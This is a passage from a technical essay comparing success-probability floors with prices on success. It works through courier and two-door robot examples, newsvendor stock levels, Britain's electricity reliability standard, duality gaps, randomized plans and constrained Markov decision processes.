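Heavy tails don't always make reliability prohibitively expensive at the floors people use. A task whose cost is (1/(1 − p))^(1/3) − 1 costs 1.7, 3.6 and 9.0 at the three floors in the table. That is less than the exponential example at the first two floors and only a little more at 0.999, although the price at 0.999 is 3,333, over three times the exponential example's.

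In practice, the tail is the part of the distribution a planner knows least about. Deo and Murthy note that with N observations and no assumptions about the distribution, nobody can identify a plan whose failure rate is below 1/N. They ran the standard method, which replaces the true probability with the frequency in the sample, on 1,000 observations. The resulting plans missed the success target whenever it was above 0.99, and none had a true failure rate below 1 in 1,000, however high the target. A price computed from such data for a floor of 0.9999 therefore depends on what the planner assumes about the tail.

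Guarding against a wrong distribution by requiring the floor to hold for every distribution in some plausible set can also be expensive. If the planner trusts only the mean and the standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality gives a worst-case margin of σ times the square root of p/(1 − p). At the three floors this margin is 4.4σ, 9.9σ and 31.6σ, compared with 1.6σ, 2.3σ and 3.1σ if demand is known to be normal. Deo and Murthy prove that several popular methods of this type, including moment-based ones, lead to exponentially higher costs as the floor nears 1. Methods that keep the correct distribution for each uncertain quantity, and are cautious only about how the quantities move together, cost at most a constant factor more.

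### Finite prices and floors out of reach

With a finite list of plans, such as the traveller's four, the price changes in steps and stays finite up to the highest attainable chance of success. Her last step, to the 90-minute plan with its 0.999 chance of catching the train, comes at a price of about 5,556 minutes.

The top price is finite because she listed only four plans. If she added a fifth with 400 spare minutes and a 0.9999 chance, she would choose it only at a price of at least about 344,000 minutes. A real task usually has some further precaution that she hasn't listed, so a finite top price may only mean that her list is incomplete.

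Some failures, though, can't be prevented by spending more. Suppose that in the exponential example there is a 1% chance that the task is impossible, whatever the agent does. Spending x then succeeds with probability 0.99·(1 − e^(−x)). The least cost of meeting a floor p is ln(0.99/(0.99 − p)), and the price is 1/(0.99 − p). At a floor of 0.95 the price is 25, compared with 20 when the task is always possible. It rises to 100 at a floor of 0.98 and 1,000 at 0.989, and grows without bound as the floor approaches 0.99. No amount of spending can meet a floor of 0.99 or higher.

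The agent's own doubt has the same effect. An agent that gives a 1% probability to a faulty sensor, or to a mistake in its model of the task that more effort cannot repair, has no plan that it believes will succeed with probability above 0.99. A floor of 0.995 is therefore infeasible for the agent, which computes S(π) from its own beliefs, even if its designer knows that the sensor works and the floor is easy to reach. If the agent can reduce its doubt by buying a second sensor, the cap rises and the price of floors just below the old cap falls.

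A priced agent still spends a limited amount under the cap. At a price of 1,000 it spends 6.9 and succeeds with probability 0.989, and even at a price of a million it spends only 13.8. An agent with a floor of 0.995 has no plan that satisfies its instruction, so it needs a separate rule for this case. Pan and colleagues have their vehicle maximize its probability of success. In this example that probability has no maximum, because every extra dollar brings it closer to 0.99 without reaching it, so the agent would spend everything it has. A floor set slightly too high can therefore remove any limit on spending, unless the fallback rule also counts cost.

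### Prices implied by stock levels

Shops and warehouses often set a success floor, which is a required probability of not running out. The textbook version is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders a quantity Q before knowing the day's demand. Each unsold unit costs h and each unit of unmet demand costs b. One more unit of stock costs h if demand is below Q and saves b if demand is above Q. At the best Q, the expected cost and expected saving of one more unit are equal, so the probability of meeting all demand is b/(b + h). *Notes on the Newsvendor Model*, a set of university lecture notes, calls this fraction the critical ratio.

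Inverting the formula gives the price implied by a stock rule. A seller who requires an in-stock probability of p behaves as if each missing unit costs p/(1 − p) times as much as each unsold one. That is 19 times as much at 0.95, 99 times at 0.99, and 999 times at 0.999. A manager who considers the move from 0.99 to 0.999 modest may not realize that it implies a cost per missing unit about ten times as high.

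The shortage charge b applies to each unit short, whereas the multiplier λ is a price on the probability of success. A shortage of fifty units counts the same as a shortage of one toward the success probability, but it incurs fifty times the charge. If demand is normal with a standard deviation of 100 units and the holding cost is £1 per unit, then at a floor of 0.95 one more unit of stock adds about £0.95 to the expected holding cost and about 0.00103 to the in-stock probability. λ is therefore about £921 per unit of probability, or £9.21 per percentage point, while b is £19 per unit short. Between floors of 0.95 and 0.999, b rises 53-fold and λ rises 32-fold.

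Both prices give the same order quantity, which is why inventory theorists move between the two kinds of model. *On the relationship between cost and service models for general inventory systems* (van Houtum and Zijm, 2000) surveys such links for systems with one or several stages. It matches types of penalty cost to equivalent service measures and shows how to derive the best policy under a service requirement from the cost-optimal policies of a related problem with penalties. This is a practical form of the equivalence, but each service measure has its own kind of penalty.

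### Choosing the floor from a price

So far we have fixed the floor and derived the price from it. A planner who knows the price can instead treat the probability level as another decision variable.

Ishii, Nishida and Nanbu (1978), in *A Generalized Chance Constraint Programming Problem*, build this choice into the model. Each plan's cost is normally distributed. The planner chooses a plan, a ceiling f, and a probability α ≥ 1/2 that the actual cost stays under the ceiling, to minimize f − λα. The ceiling takes the place of the floor agent's cost, and staying under it counts as success. If a plan's cost has standard deviation σ, the ceiling must be q standard deviations above the mean, where Φ(q) = α. The best α satisfies λ·φ(q) = σ, or λ = σ/φ(q). This is the formula for the price in the table, but here the price λ is given and the formula determines the probability.

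At a price of 20σ the best level α is 0.979, at 100σ it is 0.997, and at 1,000σ it is 0.9997. If the price is below about 2.5σ, raising α even slightly above one half costs more than it gains, so α stays at one half, the lowest level the model allows.

As q rises, the best plan shifts towards options with a higher average cost but less variation in cost, so σ falls and adding reliability raises the cost less than it would with a fixed plan. Several combinations of plan and level can satisfy λ·φ(q) = σ without being the best. Ishii and colleagues found no convenient test for identifying the best combination, so their algorithm has to search all the candidates.

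A later paper applies a similar idea to power grids. Grid operators keep generators ready to change their output quickly, which is called ramping capacity, and must decide how likely it should be that this capacity is enough. *An Adjustable Chance-Constrained Approach for Flexible Ramping Capacity Allocation* (2017) chooses that confidence level together with the generators' output and reserves to minimize expected losses plus control costs. At the optimum, a higher or lower confidence level would increase this total.

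### A reliability standard for electricity

Governments have used the same reasoning to decide how often an electricity system may run short. The UK government's *Reliability Standard Methodology* (2013) derives Great Britain's standard from two prices. One is the value of lost load, the compensation customers would need for going without a megawatt-hour of electricity. The other is the cost of new entry, the yearly cost of keeping one more kilowatt of capacity, from the cheapest new power station, available for peak demand. The standard is a loss of load expectation, the expected number of hours a year in which supply falls short of demand.

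If supply falls short for an average of H hours a year, one extra kilowatt of capacity delivers H more kilowatt-hours when they are needed, worth H times the value of lost load. Adding capacity is worthwhile until that value falls to the cost of new entry, so the best H is the cost of new entry divided by the value of lost load. The central estimates were £47.18 per kilowatt a year and £16,950 per megawatt-hour, or £16.95 per kilowatt-hour, so H = 47.18/16.95 = 2.78 hours.

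This is close to the newsvendor's calculation, except that the system pays for each kilowatt whether or not anyone uses it. A kilowatt costs about half a penny an hour when spread over the 8,760 hours of a year. A lost kilowatt-hour is worth about 3,150 times as much, and 1/3,150 of a year is 2.78 hours. In general, a floor of p implies a value-to-cost ratio of 1/(1 − p) when the planner pays for all capacity, and p/(1 − p) when the planner pays only for unused capacity. The two ratios are almost equal when p is close to 1.

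The estimates are uncertain, particularly the value of lost load, which came from a survey of households and small businesses by the consultancy London Economics. People asked for more money to accept a power cut than they would pay to avoid one, and the officials used the larger figures. The value was £10,290 for households alone and £35,490 for small businesses alone. Combining these values with estimates of £31.89 to £66.21 for the cost of new entry gives a range of 0.90 to 6.43 hours.

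*The Electricity Capacity Regulations 2014* set the standard at 3 hours. As a success floor, this means supply is sufficient in about 99.966% of hours. With the cost of new entry still at £47.18, a standard of exactly 3 hours implies a value of lost load of about £15,700, slightly less than the survey's figure.

Other countries' standards range from 0.99 hours a year in Sweden through 3 hours in France and Italy to 15 in Czechia, according to a list by the Belgian grid operator, Elia (2024). All four countries used a common EU method based on the same two prices. At Britain's cost of new entry, 0.99 hours would imply a value of lost load of about £48,000 and 15 hours about £3,100, although some of the gap must come from differences in the cost of plants. Much of North America plans to a rule of thumb known as "1-day-in-10", which is the most common criterion of its kind according to the Energy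 Systems Integration Group (ESIG, 2024). The rule influences billions of dollars of investment and, like any such rule, implies a price, whether or not planners have worked it out.

Britain now buys more capacity than its legal standard requires. The law firm CMS reports in *Capacity Market reset* that in July 2026 the government kept the 3-hour standard for its next two capacity auctions. Yet in its *Winter Outlook 2026-27*, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the grid, expects a loss of load below 0.1 hours in the coming winter. An expert panel, in a report published by the UK government (2024), had already put one proposed auction target at around 0.1 hours and raised a concern that critics might see the target as increasingly risk-averse. At a cost of new entry of £47.18, a standard of 0.1 hours implies a value of lost load of about £472,000 per megawatt-hour, 28 times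 the official one.

That figure probably overstates how much the planners value reliability. They expect 0.1 hours if their central forecast is right, but they choose the capacity by comparing a range of scenarios, including ones with higher demand or missing power stations. Averaged over all of these, the expected shortfall would be larger and the implied price lower. The legal definition of a loss of load has the opposite effect. In British law, it begins when the operator starts taking emergency measures, such as lowering the voltage, and most such hours would pass without anyone losing power. The value of lost load was estimated for actual disconnections, so the implied price per disconnection is higher.

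The current panel, in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026), interprets the purchases since 2014 as a revealed preference for more security than the standard requires. It also notes that NESO would lose some of its reputation in a blackout but pays none of the cost of excess capacity, so one would expect it to lean towards buying too much, though the panel has no evidence that it has substantially exploited its position. Both official prices are more than ten years old. The panel wants the department to revise them and the standard together to reflect the level of risk that ministers have in practice been choosing.

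## Plans that no price can select

Each of the traveller's four plans is best at some price, even though her frontier is a staircase rather than a convex curve. Other menus, including some with only four options, contain a plan that an agent minimizing cost under a success floor would choose but an agent maximizing at a price never would.

### A menu with an unsupported plan

Suppose a document has to reach an office by noon. The sender can do nothing, use the ordinary post (plan A), hire a cheap courier (plan B) or hire a better courier (plan C). The figures in this example are invented.

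| Plan | Cost, C | Chance of arriving in time, S | 10·S − C | 18.37·S − C | 25·S − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | $1 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 8.2 | 11.5 |
| B | $9 | 0.90 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| C | $10 | 0.99 | −0.1 | 8.2 | 14.8 |

With a floor of 0.90, only B and C qualify, and the floor agent picks B because it is a dollar cheaper. It picks B for every floor above 0.50 and up to 0.90.

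The priced agent does nothing at prices below $2, uses the post at prices from $2 to about $18.37, and uses C at higher prices. The switch to C comes at 9/0.49 dollars because C costs $9 more than the post and adds 0.49 to the chance of success. No price makes B the best choice. B costs $8 more than the post and adds 0.40 to the chance of success, so it beats the post only at prices above $20. C costs $1 more than B and adds another 0.09, so B beats C only at prices below about $11.11.

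On the plot of cost against success, the straight line from A to C passes through $8.35 at a success probability of 0.90, and B lies 65 cents above it. Every line through B therefore has A or C below it, so B has no supporting line. Such a plan is called unsupported, meaning that it is the cheapest single plan for some success floor but is not best at any price. If the cheap courier charged $8, B would lie below the line from A to C and would be best at every price between $17.50 and about $22.22. If the courier's charge put B exactly on the line, B would be best only at a price of $18.37, tied with A and C. *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) classifies these three cases as unsupported, supported extreme and supported non-extreme points, respectively.

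Research on multi-objective optimization has studied such plans at length. A plan is efficient if no other plan does better on one objective without doing worse on another. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Bachtler, 2026) notes that minimizing a weighted sum of the objectives, as one does when optimizing at a price, cannot in general find every efficient plan. Limiting one objective and optimizing the other, as one does with a floor, can find them all.

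Unsupported plans are common when choices come in whole units. *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019) reports that they may be most of the efficient solutions in integer problems with several objectives, and *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) reports that their number may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution*, a 1968 letter about choosing investment projects that an investor either funds or doesn't, shows that prices can produce the best selection if and only if it is a corner of the set of selections that would be possible if projects could be partly funded.

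### The dispute over "fail-safe"

A sender who adjusts a price to reach the 0.90 floor sees the chance of success jump from 0.50 to 0.99 as the price passes $18.37. In Everett's method, the range of probabilities between those two values is a gap. The duality gap is different because it is an amount of cost. At a floor of 0.90, the highest lower bound on cost that any price gives is $8.35. B costs $9, so the duality gap is 65 cents.

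Everett claims in the abstract of *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* that his method succeeds in "a surprising fraction of cases". Charnes and Cooper (1965), the founders of chance-constrained programming, disputed his word "fail-safe" in *A Note on the “Fail-Safe” Properties of the “Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method”*. Their objection concerned problems in which only the objective is non-convex.

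The search for a key in 100 boxes becomes such a problem if the seller gives a quantity discount, so that n boxes cost 10√n pounds. Each box still adds 0.01 to the chance of success but costs less than the one before. At any price below £100 the priced agent orders no boxes, and at any price above £100 it orders all of them. Both problems are trivial to solve, but neither answer is close to the 25 boxes that a success floor of 0.25 requires.

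Everett (1965) replied in the same issue, in *Comments on Preceding Note*. The two sides meant different guarantees by the word. Everett's covers the plans that the method does return. The post is the cheapest way to get a 0.50 chance and C the cheapest way to get 0.99, so each is a correct answer for a floor other than the one set, and the sender can see this from its success probability. Charnes and Cooper wanted the cheapest plan for the floor that was set. For someone who has to meet a floor of 0.90 at the least cost, their complaint is the one that matters. Brooks and Geoffrion took a similar view a year later, writing that suitable multipliers do not exist for many problems of practical interest.

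Shapiro (1977), in *A Survey of Lagrangean Techniques for Discrete Optimization*, uses "fail-safe" for a larger procedure that uses the prices within branch and bound. This search splits the options into groups and discards any group whose lower bound on cost exceeds the cost of a plan already found. In the example, the price gives plan C at $10 and a lower bound of $8.35. The search must then check for plans between those two costs, and it finds B at $9.

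A sender who can't search any further can use the same two figures to limit the possible waste from choosing C. C meets the floor, and no plan that meets it can cost less than $8.35, so choosing C wastes at most $1.65. Brooks and Geoffrion expected the approximation to be good when the available plans lie densely along the lower boundary of the plot, because the gaps are then narrow.

### Closing the gap with a lottery

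A randomized plan can combine the priced agent's answers directly, though Charnes and Cooper saw no way to combine them into a reasonable approximation. Suppose the sender chooses C with probability q and the post otherwise. The chance of success is 0.99q + 0.50(1 − q), which equals 0.90 when q = 0.40/0.49, or about 0.816. The expected cost is 10q + 1·(1 − q) = 1 + 9q, or $8.35. This plan costs 65 cents less than B on average and is equally likely to succeed, so a floor agent that may use lotteries won't choose B.

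By the same reasoning, every frontier is convex once lotteries are available. A lottery can choose the cheapest plan for a floor p₁ with probability 1 − q and the cheapest plan for a floor p₂ with probability q. It succeeds with probability at least (1 − q)·p₁ + q·p₂ and costs (1 − q)·c*(p₁) + q·c*(p₂) on average. The least cost of meeting that intermediate floor is no higher than this average, so the frontier never rises above the straight line between two of its points, which is what convexity means. In the example, the frontier becomes two straight pieces, with slope 2 from the origin to A and slope 18.37 from A to C.

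The argument depends on averaging both quantities over the draw. A rule that no single delivery may cost more than $9 would forbid this lottery, because the draw sometimes selects C, which costs more.

For a finite menu, finding the best lottery is a linear program: the unknowns are the plans' probabilities, and the objective and constraints are linear in them. Brooks and Geoffrion arrived at this program while looking for a way to compute Everett's multipliers. They noted that its solution needs at most one more plan than there are constraints, so a single success floor requires at most two plans. *Non-Linear Programming with Randomization* (Fromovitz, 1965) had already treated general problems in which the objective and constraints are expectations over a randomized decision.

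Shapiro states that, for arbitrary problems of this kind, replacing a constraint with a price is equivalent to allowing lotteries over the options. The highest lower bound that any price can give is therefore the least cost with lotteries, $8.35 here, and the duality gap is the amount a lottery would save over the best single plan.

However, the price still doesn't choose the lottery. The priced value of a mixture is the average of the priced values of its components, so a mixture can be best only if each of its components is best too, a fact that Bachtler proves for any number of objectives. At $18.37 the post and C both have a priced value of 8.18. So does every mixture of them, from all post to all C, and the priced agent has no reason to prefer the 0.816 odds to any others. At a price one cent lower it uses only the post, and at one cent higher only C. A tie-breaking rule could make it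 pick the mixture that succeeds with probability 0.90, but that rule would be the floor under another name. (Agents that learn the price over many steps run into the same ties.)

Every floor strictly between 0.50 and 0.99 has the same shadow price of $18.37, so someone who knew only the price could not tell whether the sender wanted a 0.60 or a 0.95 chance of success.

### Equal values, a shared plan and identical sets of plans

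The statement that a floor is equivalent to a price can therefore mean at least three different things:

- The least cost of meeting the floor equals the highest lower bound that any price gives, so the duality gap is zero.
- At some price, the floor agent's plan is among the priced agent's best plans.
- At some price, the two agents have exactly the same set of best plans.

| Floor | Lotteries allowed | Equal values | Shared plan | Identical sets |
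|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | No | No: $9 against $8.35 | No | No |
| 0.90 | Yes | Yes: $8.35 | Yes, at $18.37 | No |
| 0.95 | No | No: $10 against $9.27 | Yes, C above $18.37 | Yes, C above $18.37 |
| 0.99 | Either | Yes: $10 | Yes, C above $18.37 | Yes, C above $18.37 |

If the cost of the floor agent's plan equals the lower bound at some price, that plan is also best at that price. The plan meets the floor, so its Lagrangian is no higher than its cost, and no plan has a Lagrangian below the lower bound.

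The reverse doesn't hold, because there can be a duality gap even when some price selects the floor agent's plan. With a floor of 0.95 and no lotteries, the floor agent has to take C, which exceeds the floor by 0.04. A priced agent with a price of $20 also takes C, yet there is a duality gap of about 73 cents. A gap means only that a lottery would save money.

With lotteries and a floor of 0.90, only the claim about identical sets fails. This doesn't affect finding the cost of meeting the floor or checking that a proposed plan is optimal, but it matters when the agent is given a price in the hope that it will behave as it would under the floor. The priced agent may use the post every time and succeed half the time while following its instruction exactly. Shapiro lists this among the ways multipliers can fail in practice, since the calculation may return one of several tied solutions when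 a different one is needed.

### Whether a lottery is acceptable

Brooks and Geoffrion thought that where randomized strategies have an acceptable interpretation, the planner should have allowed them from the start. Whether they are acceptable depends on who bears the consequences of the draw. Over 100 documents, the lottery sends about 82 by courier C and 18 by post, and about 10 arrive late, the same number as with courier B. But about nine of those ten went by post. A client whose document went by post had only an even chance of on-time delivery, and would take little comfort in knowing that the chance was 0.90 before the draw.

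Another objection to randomized policies is that they are unpredictable. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and argues that deterministic policies, which don't randomize, are easier to implement and trust, and help several agents coordinate. But they can be harder to compute. When the constraint is on an expectation, linear programming finds the best randomized policy efficiently, whereas finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. McMahan's algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best deterministic policy in polynomial time for constraints of this type.

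The same trade-off appears in work on fair classification, where a program has to sort people accurately while treating groups alike. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which the only deterministic rules that satisfy the fairness constraint are accepting everyone and accepting no one. Each is wrong half the time, but a randomized rule satisfies the constraint with an error rate of 3/8. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) favours randomized rules because people find them harder to game, but warns that existing regulations in some areas may limit their use.

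When a user insists on a deterministic rule, *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) accepts some loss of accuracy or a mild breach of the constraint. One of its methods keeps the multiplier already found and picks the best single classifier for it. In the document example, the post and C tie at a price of $18.37, so this method could pick either. The post would breach the constraint by more than a mild amount, so the sender should take C and pay the extra $1.65.

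Reproducibility is easier to achieve. A lottery is an ordinary plan with one more input, the random number, so anyone who has the number can repeat the choice. *Retriever* (2026), a system for robots that handle objects over long tasks, records the random draws, or the seeds that generate them, and uses them as inputs when it replays a run. It doesn't guarantee that two live runs will round numbers identically, because rounding can vary with the hardware. A record of the draws also helps with accountability, because an auditor can check whether the odds were 0.816. The auditor would need many draws to do this, since a single delivery by post is consistent with those odds but 60 in 100 would be hard to reconcile with them.

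When the floor applies to the average over many documents, the sender needs a lottery for at most one of them. Shapiro shows this for many separate tasks linked by one constraint. For 100 documents and an average floor of 0.90, the sender can assign 81 to C and 18 to the post and choose between them by lottery for the last one, at a total cost of $834.69. Without a lottery, the cheapest assignment costs $836, or $8.36 each. It sends 80 by C, 18 by post and two by courier B, which fill the small remainder.

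### Frontiers that are convex without lotteries

A planner who rules out lotteries needs another reason to expect a convex frontier. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* calls this condition difficult to check directly, so planners usually rely on sufficient conditions like those of Borwein and Zhu. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives a weaker requirement, that the attainable combinations of objectives, together with all worse combinations, form a convex set. Then every plan that no other plan beats in all objectives at once is best for some set of weights.

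When a supplier builds capacity for normally distributed demand, the frontier of least cost against success floor is not convex at floors below one half. A theorem that András Prékopa proved in the early 1970s still helps with many problems of this kind. It applies to log-concave distributions, whose density has a concave logarithm, such as the normal, exponential and uniform. If the uncertain demands have such a joint distribution, the logarithm of the probability that capacity covers all of them is a concave function of the capacities. The plans that meet any given floor then form a convex set. If the cost is convex too, a search that keeps making small improvements cannot get stuck before it reaches the cheapest plan that meets the floor.

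This makes the floor agent's problem tractable, but it doesn't guarantee a matching price. Suppose mean demand is 10σ, where σ is the standard deviation of demand, and capacity costs £1 a unit. A floor of 0.95 requires a capacity of 11.64σ, and the slope of the frontier there is 9.7σ. At that price the expected value of success is 0.95 × 9.7σ, or 9.2σ. This is less than the 11.64σ that the capacity costs, so a priced agent builds nothing if it has that option. It starts building only when the price reaches about 12.2σ, and it then jumps straight to a success probability of about 0.96. The slope is a valid price only for floors above that level, or for a supplier that must build.

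Nearly every floor falls in the gap, but the amount a lottery can save varies widely. At a floor of 0.95, a lottery between building nothing and building for a success probability of 0.96 saves less than 0.02σ. At a floor of 0.50, a lottery between the same two plans cuts the cost from 10σ to about 6.1σ.

Prékopa's theorem does supply a price on log p. Under his condition and a convex cost, the least cost is a convex function of log p. The supporting-line argument then works with log p on the horizontal axis, so with a suitable m, an agent that maximizes m·log S(π) − C(π) can match any floor below the highest attainable probability. With m = 9.2σ, the supplier builds for a success probability of 0.95. This agent is not an expected-utility maximizer in the sense used here, because the logarithm of a probability is not an average over outcomes.

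Taking the logarithm does not help courier B, because a menu of four options is not convex. B beats the post only if m is above 13.6 and beats C only if m is below 10.5, so no value of m selects it.

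## Tasks with many steps, and agents that learn the price

The sender chose once from four plans, but a robot crossing a building makes hundreds of choices, and the right one at each point depends on how the earlier ones turned out. If a plan assigns one action to each situation, then 20 situations with 10 possible actions each allow 10²⁰ plans. That is too many to compare one by one, so planners need a more compact description of what a plan does. With that description, one can show that a success floor on a long task still has a matching price, although the price often doesn't determine which plan to use.

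### Success as an expected reward

The standard model for such tasks is the Markov decision process (MDP). It specifies the states the agent can be in, the actions available in each state, the cost of each action, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A plan in this model is a policy, which gives either one action for each state or the probability of choosing each of several actions.

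Suppose a robot has to get through two doors to deliver a parcel. At each door it can use a careful method, which costs $1 and always works, or a quick method, which is free and works half the time. If the quick method fails, the door jams and so does the delivery. A robot that is careful with probability q₁ at the first door and q₂ at the second has this chance of success and expected cost:

S = (½ + ½q₁)·(½ + ½q₂)

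C = q₁ + (½ + ½q₁)·q₂

The cost multiplies q₂ by the chance of reaching the second door. Both formulas contain the product q₁q₂, so they are neither convex nor concave. Borwein and Zhu's conditions for a convex frontier therefore fail when one describes the robot by q₁ and q₂.

Treating success as a reward simplifies the problem. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it first reaches the goal and nothing at any other time, so its expected total reward is the probability of success. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld write this probability as a sum over time steps, where each term is the probability that the agent first reaches the goal at that step. Each successful run first reaches the goal at exactly one step, so the sum counts it once.

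An occupancy measure records how often a policy takes each action in each state. For a task that ends, let x(s, a) be the expected number of times in a run that the agent takes action a in state s. If that action costs c(s, a) and leads straight to the goal with probability g(s, a), then

S = Σ g(s, a)·x(s, a) and C = Σ c(s, a)·x(s, a).

Both are linear in x, so the success floor is one linear constraint, Σ g·x ≥ p. For x to come from a policy, the expected number of actions in each state must equal the expected number of arrivals there. The robot acts once at the first door, so its two entries for that door add up to 1. Its entries for the second door add up to its chance of getting there, x(1, careful) + ½·x(1, quick). These conditions are also linear, so the floor agent's problem is a linear program, as it was for lotteries over a finite menu.

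An agent can't achieve more if its policy also uses memory of what has happened so far, or a coin toss before the start. Csaba Szepesvári shows this in a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. Any policy has the same occupancy measure as a memoryless one, which takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s. He proves it for rewards that count for less the later they arrive, and the same construction works for the robot.

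Suppose the robot tosses a coin before it starts, and is careful at both doors on heads and quick at both on tails. At the first door it is careful half the time. It reaches the second door on every heads and on half of the tails, so the entries there are 0.5 for careful and 0.25 for quick. A memoryless robot matches these entries by being careful with probability ½ at the first door and 0.5/0.75, or ⅔, at the second. Both robots succeed with probability 0.625 and spend $1 on average. A robot that is careful with probability ½ at each door succeeds with probability only 0.5625 and spends about $0.88, so it does not match the average of the two policies.

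### Zero duality gap without convexity

Lotteries make every frontier convex, and a memoryless policy that randomizes with the right odds can match any lottery. The main theorem of *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) is based on this idea. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from rewards, and the constrained version sets thresholds on some of those rewards. The theorem requires that the rewards be bounded and that some policy exceed every threshold by a margin (Slater's condition).

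The proof takes the best policies for two sets of thresholds and averages their occupancy measures. The set of possible occupancy measures is convex, so some policy has this average as its occupancy measure. Rewards are linear in the occupancy measure, so this policy meets the average of the thresholds and earns the average of the two objectives. The best attainable objective is therefore a concave function of the thresholds, or a convex one if the objective is a cost to minimize. Together with Slater's condition, this implies a zero duality gap.

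The robot has four policies that involve no chance in its own choices.

| First door | Second door | S | C | 2.5·S − C | 3·S − C | 3.5·S − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | Quick | 0.25 | $0 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Quick | Careful | 0.50 | $0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Careful | Quick | 0.50 | $1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Careful | Careful | 1.00 | $2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

Being careful costs less on average at the second door than at the first, because half of the robots that hurry through the first door fail there and never reach the second. With a success floor of 0.75, the cheapest policy is always careful at the second door and careful at the first with probability ½, for an average cost of $1.25. At a price of $3, the maximum priced value is $1.00, so any policy that meets the floor must cost at least $3 × 0.75 − $1.00 = $1.25. The cheapest policy's cost equals this lower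 bound, so there is no duality gap.

Paternain and colleagues prove their theorem for discounted rewards, where a reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ below 1. Under a success floor, every success counts equally, however late it comes. With γ = 0.99, a delivery at step 100 counts as only 0.37 of a success, so a floor of 0.95 on the discounted total would rule out plans that almost always succeed. The result also holds without discounting, and without Slater's condition, if the task has a deadline and finitely many states and actions. The problem is then a linear program, and a linear program with a finite optimum has no duality gap. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) uses this setting, with a fixed number of steps per attempt and equal weight on every step.

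An agent's policy is often a neural network, which can't represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can come within ε of any policy in every state, its occupancy measure is off by at most ε/(1 − γ), so a good enough network makes the duality gap arbitrarily small. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 100ε, so small errors in each state can matter a lot in a long task.

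### The right price and the wrong policy

Even with a zero gap, the floor agent can't always solve its problem by finding the best price, adding success multiplied by that price to the other rewards, and solving the resulting ordinary MDP. Szepesvári calls the argument for this method "seriously flawed". An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic best policy, so if every policy that solves the constrained problem has to randomize, the method can return one that doesn't solve it. For the robot, "quick, then careful" is a best policy at a price of $3, but it succeeds half the time, not three quarters.

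His own example has two states, left and right, and two rewards. An agent on the left can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 of the main reward and −1 of the second reward. An agent on the right can only stay, which earns 1 of each. Only the first step counts. The agent must maximize the expected main reward while keeping the expected second reward at zero or above.

Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8 and, if it does, moves right with probability q. Its expected main reward is 0.8q + 0.2 and its expected second reward is 0.2 − 0.8q. The second reward must be at least 0, so q can be at most 0.25. The best policy uses q = 0.25 and gets an expected main reward of 0.4. Always moving right would raise the main reward to 1.0 but violate the constraint with a second reward of −0.6, while never moving would satisfy the constraint but give a main reward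 of only 0.2.

With a price λ on the second reward, moving right is worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0. The agent always moves if λ < 1, never moves if λ > 1, and is indifferent if λ = 1. The correct policy, with q = 0.25, is optimal at λ = 1, but so is every other policy, including the one that breaks the constraint.

Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Alice knows that Bob picks each move a third of the time, every strategy gives her an expected gain of zero. She should still mix evenly, because Bob could exploit any other strategy. Similarly, a solution to the constrained problem has to be a best policy at the right price and also leave nothing to gain from changing the price. Solving the priced problem once checks only the first condition.

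With n constraints, some optimal memoryless policy randomizes in at most n states, so a single success floor requires randomizing in at most one, as with the robot's first door. The best probabilities depend on where the agent is likely to start. If the agent in the two-state example starts on the left with probability 0.6, the best q is ⅔, and if it is certain to start there, the best q is 0. A priced agent faces an ordinary MDP, which has one policy that is best from every starting point, so replanning after news causes trouble for a floor agent but not for a priced one.

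Szepesvári compares this with the "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, which holds that goals can be well thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward. He concludes that the hypothesis appears limiting for problems with thresholds. His argument shows that combining the rewards isn't enough to solve such a problem, because although the best policy maximizes a single combined reward, other policies tie with it.

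### A price on failure, set in advance

Some planners set the price beforehand, by deciding how bad failure is, instead of searching for it. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld assign a penalty D to hitting a dead end, which plays the role of the price λ. In one of their examples, a person remembers on the day of a concert in another city that she has an expensive ticket for it. A business jet would almost certainly get her there, while a much cheaper airline flight has a connection she might miss. Missing the concert costs her the price of the concert ticket, so she should take the airline flight. In their other example, climbing Mount Everest, failure can mean death, and the climbers may refuse to put any finite price on it.

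In the obvious version of the model, the agent pays D only when it reaches a dead end, and a state from which success is possible can then be worse than a dead end. Suppose D is 100 and the only action left costs 10.1, reaches the goal with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost is 10.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 100.1, more than the 100 for a dead end. Raising D doesn't help, because they set the action's cost at (D + 1)/10, which rises with D. Their rule that the agent may give up and pay D keeps any state from being worse than a dead end, and it turns the problem into an ordinary MDP with one extra action that reaches the goal at a cost of D.

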